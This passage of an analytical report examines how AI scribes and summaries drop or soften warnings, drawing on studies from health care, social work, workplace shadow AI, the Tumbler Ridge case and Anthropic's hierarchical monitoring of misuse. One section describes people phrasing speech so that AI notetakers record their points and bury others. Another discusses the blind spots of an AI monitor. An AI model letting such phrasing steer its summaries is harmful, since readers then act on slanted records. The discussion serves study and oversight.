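Verma's experiment offers only limited support for the idea that summaries save time. Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions finished sooner, but they may have used it most for the easier patients. Practice had a larger effect than access to the summary, with the average time falling from 12.5 minutes for a physician's first patient to 8.6 for the last. The physicians also had time to consult the record in both conditions, so the results don't show how they would have done with only three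 minutes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* recommends using AI summaries as a starting point when time is short, but not as a replacement for reading the chart. This advice is reasonable for a doctor with one patient, but a director responsible for forty buildings would find it harder to follow.

### Doctors, shoppers and directors

A director differs from all these readers, mostly in ways that make a lost warning harder to notice. Doctors know what a patient's history should contain, so they may notice a missing test result, but the housing director is a lawyer and doesn't know what a boiler report normally mentions. The physicians in Biro's study also faced errors in 4 of 18 drafts. If only one summary in a thousand lacks something serious, a reader has much less reason to look for omissions.

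On the other hand, a director has more at stake than a participant choosing garbage bags for an imaginary friend, and he can call the technician. But he might not change his mind after the call, especially if he has earlier decisions to defend. Wang's participants had no such decisions, and they had known each product for a minute or two when the reviews contradicted the summary. NASA's managers had approved many flights with foam damage before anyone asked them to reconsider it.

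## AI summaries at work: field studies, surveys and incidents

Of the AI systems that summarize information at work, researchers have studied scribes most closely. These programs listen to a conversation and write the official note. Doctors and social workers use them with patients and families, and other people later act on the notes. Scribes are used at the bottom of the reporting chain, so anything they leave out will probably be missing from every later summary.

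### How many people use them

The English health service uses 27 different AI scribes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The charity CARE (2026) reports that 98 percent of family doctors have access to one through a single software platform. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) reports that 85 local authorities used the same tool for social work in 2025. The government wants more services to adopt scribes, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced advice for those services in November.

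People who have access to AI scribes often don't use them. In a randomized trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, doctors given one of two scribes used it in 30 to 34 percent of visits. That trial ended in January 2025, so doctors may use scribes more now. The council in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, trained 1,100 social work staff to use a scribe and has about 300 regular users.

Official counts also miss employees who use AI without permission. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organizations. All but one of the organizations reported unapproved use, and one interviewee guessed that 80 or 90 percent of people did so.

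None of these figures measures how often managers read an AI summary instead of the reports it came from, which would be more useful for studying structural secrecy than the number of scribes.

### Social workers' records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI's effects on society, published a study of AI scribes in social work in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization.

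Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the results at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Most interviewees said the tools saved time, from a few minutes now and then to several hours a week, but even enthusiastic users had found errors. One AI-written record described symptoms of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, which the social worker removed before filing it.

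That error added an alarm, but another of Bruff's examples is closer to a lost warning. A child was distressed by their parents' intense arguments at home, and the record needed to say so. The AI's document instead referred to things like the weather or somebody's pets. Whether it left out the arguments or buried them among trivia, a later reader could easily have missed them. The social worker knew what was wrong with the document because they knew what the family had said, but a team manager who saw only the record would have had no reason to ask about the parents.

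Some social workers checked the AI's text line by line, which took so long that they saved no time. Others skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. No interviewee reported AI errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. People can't report errors they fail to notice, so what they saw in colleagues' records is probably better evidence about checking, though it doesn't provide an error rate. Most councils evaluate these tools by how much time they save, partly because the councils bought them to cope with staff shortages.

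Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, gave a much more favorable account at the same webinar. Before the council had a scribe, its children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. In the pilot, staff saved up to nine hours a week on administration and said they were catching up on their case records for the first time in a long while. This is a serious argument for scribes, because warnings are also lost when exhausted social workers don't write up their records. Parker accepts that the tools' output may be as good as or better than a stretched social worker's own notes. Morgan believes the council's records have become more accurate, but he introduced the tool himself, and in his talk he didn't compare notes with recordings.

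Managers in Dumfries and Galloway also check that records are personal to each family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This may well improve the records, but it removes a clue to AI's involvement that later readers could use. Bruff argued instead for making AI's part in a record easier to identify, so that people who rely on the record can decide how much weight to give it.

*Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the original audio within 30 days as standard. A court may then have nothing to check the record against. If a parent denies having said something, the judge can't find out who is right, so a parent who did say it can safely deny it. Police and prosecutors, by contrast, have a joint procedure that stresses keeping the audio when AI transcribes evidence.

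Deleting the audio matters even more for omissions, because nobody disputes a sentence that isn't in the record. Once the audio is gone, the AI's note is in effect the source record, and no later investigator could show that the family had mentioned the arguments. The loss could therefore never meet even the first condition for a clear case of AI structural secrecy. Such losses may also affect some groups more than others. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that AI summaries of case notes omitted women's care needs, or described them in milder terms, more often than they did for similar needs in men.

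### What medical scribes leave out

Counting omissions requires a transcript of the conversation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. The consultations came from existing collections of recorded British and American encounters and from scenarios written for the study, so no real patients were involved.

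AI models searched the notes for possible errors and kept 5,898 that looked important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 31.3 percent of the notes. Omissions made up 23 percent of the findings and affected 15.4 percent of the notes.

Several kinds of error would have falsely reassured the next reader. In one consultation, the doctor still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as done that day. In a telephone consultation, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A third doctor told a patient that sudden weight gain was a warning sign needing urgent contact, but the note attached it to the instructions for booking a routine appointment. This last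 case comes very close to Vaughan's idea, because the note still mentions the weight gain but no longer presents it as urgent. Such downgraded warnings were uncommon, with ten findings from four consultations.

Like the laboratory rates of omission, these numbers depend heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Between 28 and 97 percent of a sample of notes contained a failure, depending on the standard. Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and upheld 32 of the 33 that had survived the strict review, but also all 13 that had been rejected. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error.

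Fox and colleagues also describe a pilot by Taylor and colleagues with real patients. Physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18 percent. This is close to the 15.4 percent from the transcripts, which is some reassurance about both figures. But the physicians could report only the omissions they remembered, so the true rate may be higher. According to *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, it is still unknown whether such omissions harm patients.

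### AI notes against human notes

Neither of these counts shows what a person would have left out of the same note. The largest direct comparison comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. According to UW Medicine, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardized primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

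The recordings were difficult for the scribes, while the clinicians had an easier job than they would in practice. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five recordings had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and one came from a visit where both people wore masks. Real clinics have all of these conditions, though perhaps less often. The clinicians worked from recordings with no patient in front of them, which is much easier than seeing twenty patients and writing the notes that evening. The scoring method is also questionable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two raters' scores on the original version of the scale correlated at only 0.07, so the scores depended far more on the rater than on the note.

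AI has done better in comparisons in working clinics. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small trial in which AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 overall, against 34.6 for clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Morey and colleagues of 710 emergency visits, which compared an AI scribe with human scribes, who write notes for doctors. Note quality was comparable for adults but lower with AI for children. Physicians using the AI also typed more of the note themselves and spent longer on it, so some of the quality may have come from their extra work.

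These studies suggest that AI scribes do worse than a clinician who can concentrate on a recording, and about as well as the people who write notes in a busy clinic. All the studies score each note as a whole, so they could miss a warning that was softened in the note.

### AI use that leaves no trace

Unlike a hospital that has bought an AI scribe, an organization may not know that its staff are using AI. In the Australian organizations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, staff used ChatGPT and similar programs to draft, edit and summarize reports, e-mails and regulatory text, often with no record that they had done so. One interviewee had used such a program to prepare a technical report. In some organizations, suppliers had switched on AI features inside approved software, or changed the underlying model, with little notice.

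This could prevent the kind of comparison that made NASA's accidents so informative. Investigators could compare the engineers' analysis of the foam strike with the slide that condensed it because both survived. If an engineer at a water company pastes an analysis into a chatbot on a phone and sends on the summary, a later investigator may find the summary without learning that an AI program wrote it or what text the program was given. People have always shortened reports without leaving a record, for example over the telephone, but an investigator can ask them what was said.

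Some interviewees worried that colleagues accepted AI output without checking it and that errors were entering documents and decisions. They did not describe a specific warning that was lost this way. Most of the incidents that interviewees reported involved employees uploading confidential material to public chatbots. The evidence is senior staff's accounts of their own organizations, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues inferred some of the risks from missing controls.

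Interviewees often cited the absence of serious harm as a reason to tolerate unapproved use. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this risk normalization, which is nearly the same idea as Vaughan's normalization of deviance. But the absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety. If unapproved AI use caused one serious incident per hundred organizations each year, 27 organizations would still have a 76 percent chance (0.99²⁷) of getting through a year without one. And to attribute an incident to unapproved AI use, someone would have to trace it to an unlogged chatbot conversation.

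The interviews also show a need that AI could meet. Some of the databases at one organization dated from the 1980s, and poorly connected systems made it hard for staff to combine information. Scattered data also kept NASA from seeing the trend in foam strikes. Staff turned to outside AI tools partly because the approved ones couldn't handle their data. An effective ban on these tools would therefore prevent some unrecorded summaries, but it might also end the only attempt to read the records together.

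### Speaking for the notetaker

People who know that an AI program is taking notes in a meeting can change what they say. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, predict that participants will try to get their points into the notes by using expressions such as "key takeaway," repeating themselves, keeping their statements short, and speaking early or when the topic changes. One of their invented examples is "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

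A manager who says this to keep the overrun out of the notes is concealing it, which is not structural secrecy. But the habit could spread among people with nothing to hide. If staff learn that brief, confident statements are more likely to get into the notes, the record will mostly contain what people who speak that way say, and it will leave out a technician who says "I'm not sure, but the flue looked odd." The technician could use the same trick and announce that the key risk is carbon monoxide, but he would first have to be confident enough to call it that.

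Evron and Schneier support the prediction with research on how models summarize, including their tendency to favor the beginning and end of a transcript. They give no observations of people behaving this way in meetings, and nobody seems to have measured it. People have presumably always tailored what they say to human minute-takers too.

People may also say less when they are being recorded. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* that some professionals avoid the tools because everything said becomes data, including remarks that could later look incriminating. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some children were uncomfortable with a recording device, particularly after bad experiences of police interviews. But Morgan's staff and the institute's interviewees said they felt more present in conversations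 when they didn't have to take notes, and a person who feels listened to may say more.

A survey experiment by Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, comes closest to measuring the effect on speakers. The researchers gave English carers one of three descriptions of a care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that approval dropped sharply when no check was mentioned. When the summary was checked, carers were more likely than with handwritten notes to agree that the person had given enough information for a fair decision, but they were less happy about privacy. The survey measured opinions about an imaginary assessment, so it doesn't show what a carer would leave unsaid in a real one.

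A company could test this directly by switching the notetaker on in a random half of its meetings and having someone in every meeting list the concerns that people raised. Comparing the lists from the two halves would show whether people raised fewer concerns when the notetaker was on, and comparing the lists with the notes would show which concerns the notes left out.

### Tumbler Ridge

Canadian police say 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, in February 2026 before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, and that the company had banned it without telling the police.

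According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts and escalated them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided against it. A spokesperson said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others." OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

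In this case, the AI layer picked out a few days of conversation from an enormous number and showed them to people, who would almost certainly never have found them otherwise. People then stopped the warning from going further, so the case does not meet the second condition for AI structural secrecy. It belongs with the disasters in which a warning reached an organization's decision-makers and they discounted it or felt that their rules did not call for action.

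The rule itself acted as a filter, because a threshold that requires an *imminent* risk excludes most weak signals almost by definition, including a person's description of violence eight months before committing it. NASA's database had a similar flaw, since it recorded foam damage only if someone had declared it an anomaly. In both cases, who heard about the problem depended on how it was classified. The police relied on OpenAI's classification much as NASA's outside regulators had relied on the agency's engineers.

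The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports that by February 26, 2026, OpenAI was saying that recent changes to its policy would have sent the messages to the police. This supports the view that the obstacle was the threshold for reporting, not detection. But it is easy to design a rule that catches a known case. Many people describe violence to a chatbot because they are writing fiction or are angry, and real attackers are so rare that a lower threshold would produce many mistaken reports to the police for each correct one. It is also unknown whether the police could have prevented the attack.

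### Summaries that found a pattern

AI layers can also reveal a danger that no single record shows. In February 2025, Anthropic described a system for detecting misuse of a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A reviewer who saw only one request to click a button on a website couldn't tell whether it came from someone testing the site or from someone running thousands of fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

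In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a system in which one AI step summarizes each interaction. A second step reads up to hundreds of those summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, with references to the original interactions. People then review the worrying reports. The system found misuse, mostly minor, such as advertising spam. It also flagged a type of dangerous activity that its instructions had not specifically listed.

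This working system solves the housing company's problem of scattered signs. Its result seems to contradict the relay experiments, in which notes written from earlier notes lost the pattern. One difference is that the second step reads all the first-level summaries together, while Liu's players had only the latest note. Another is that the first step looks specifically for harm, which gives it some basis for choosing which details to keep.

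Staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the originals and judged 96 percent accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough to decide whether the activity was harmful. Those are excellent results for a 2024 model, but Anthropic was evaluating its own model, and the second-level reports, which matter most for finding patterns, were harder to assess. When a report suggested misuse and reviewers agreed with it, they checked the original interactions. This procedure exposes false alarms well but can't reveal much about misuse that the reports described as harmless. Anthropic also had an unusually weak human alternative, because privacy and the volume of traffic ruled out having people read everything, so a company whose managers already know their buildings would gain less from such summaries.

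### Losses that nobody reports

Incidents become public only when somebody notices them. Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, collected errors by AI scribes in the English health service and found that patients often spotted them. Stanciuc gives four examples. One scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination" and so told a patient they had nerve damage. Another replaced a drug with one that had a similar name, and a third added advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had never given. Only the fourth error was purely an omission, of an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

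Auditors who compare notes with transcripts find a different mix of errors. In the audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of errors. One possible reason for the difference is that patients object more readily to false statements about themselves than to omissions. Counting methods could also explain some of the gap, since Fox and colleagues' own figure was 23 percent.

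Patients and doctors can catch an AI scribe's mistakes because they took part in the conversation. Higher in an organization, there may be nobody who has seen both the summary and what it describes. For example, an AI system might condense forty boiler inspection reports into one page for a director who hasn't seen the boilers, while the technicians who inspected them never see that page. Field evidence about scribes therefore covers the setting where people are best placed to notice missing information, and a lack of complaints about summaries for executives would be very little evidence that nothing was lost.

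Vendors carry out many of the evaluations, and their results depend on the method at least as much as those of independent evaluations do. Fox and colleagues describe one vendor's study of 385 consultations in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2 percent. A buyer who saw only the clinicians' figure would think the product four times as reliable. In another vendor's comparison, raters reported invented content in 31 percent of AI notes and in 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits. This result is more believable because it is unflattering to the product, but raters who found invented content in a fifth of physicians' notes may have been counting ordinary inferences. Fox and colleagues also have a business interest in showing that scribes need checking.

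Councils could get better evidence cheaply. The tool deletes audio after 30 days, which is long enough to compare a random sample of notes with the recordings and to have social workers write some notes from the same recordings. AI could do part of the comparison, but it would need adjusting first, because in Fox and colleagues' companion study of AI checkers, the thresholds that worked on notes with planted errors did not carry over to notes from real products.
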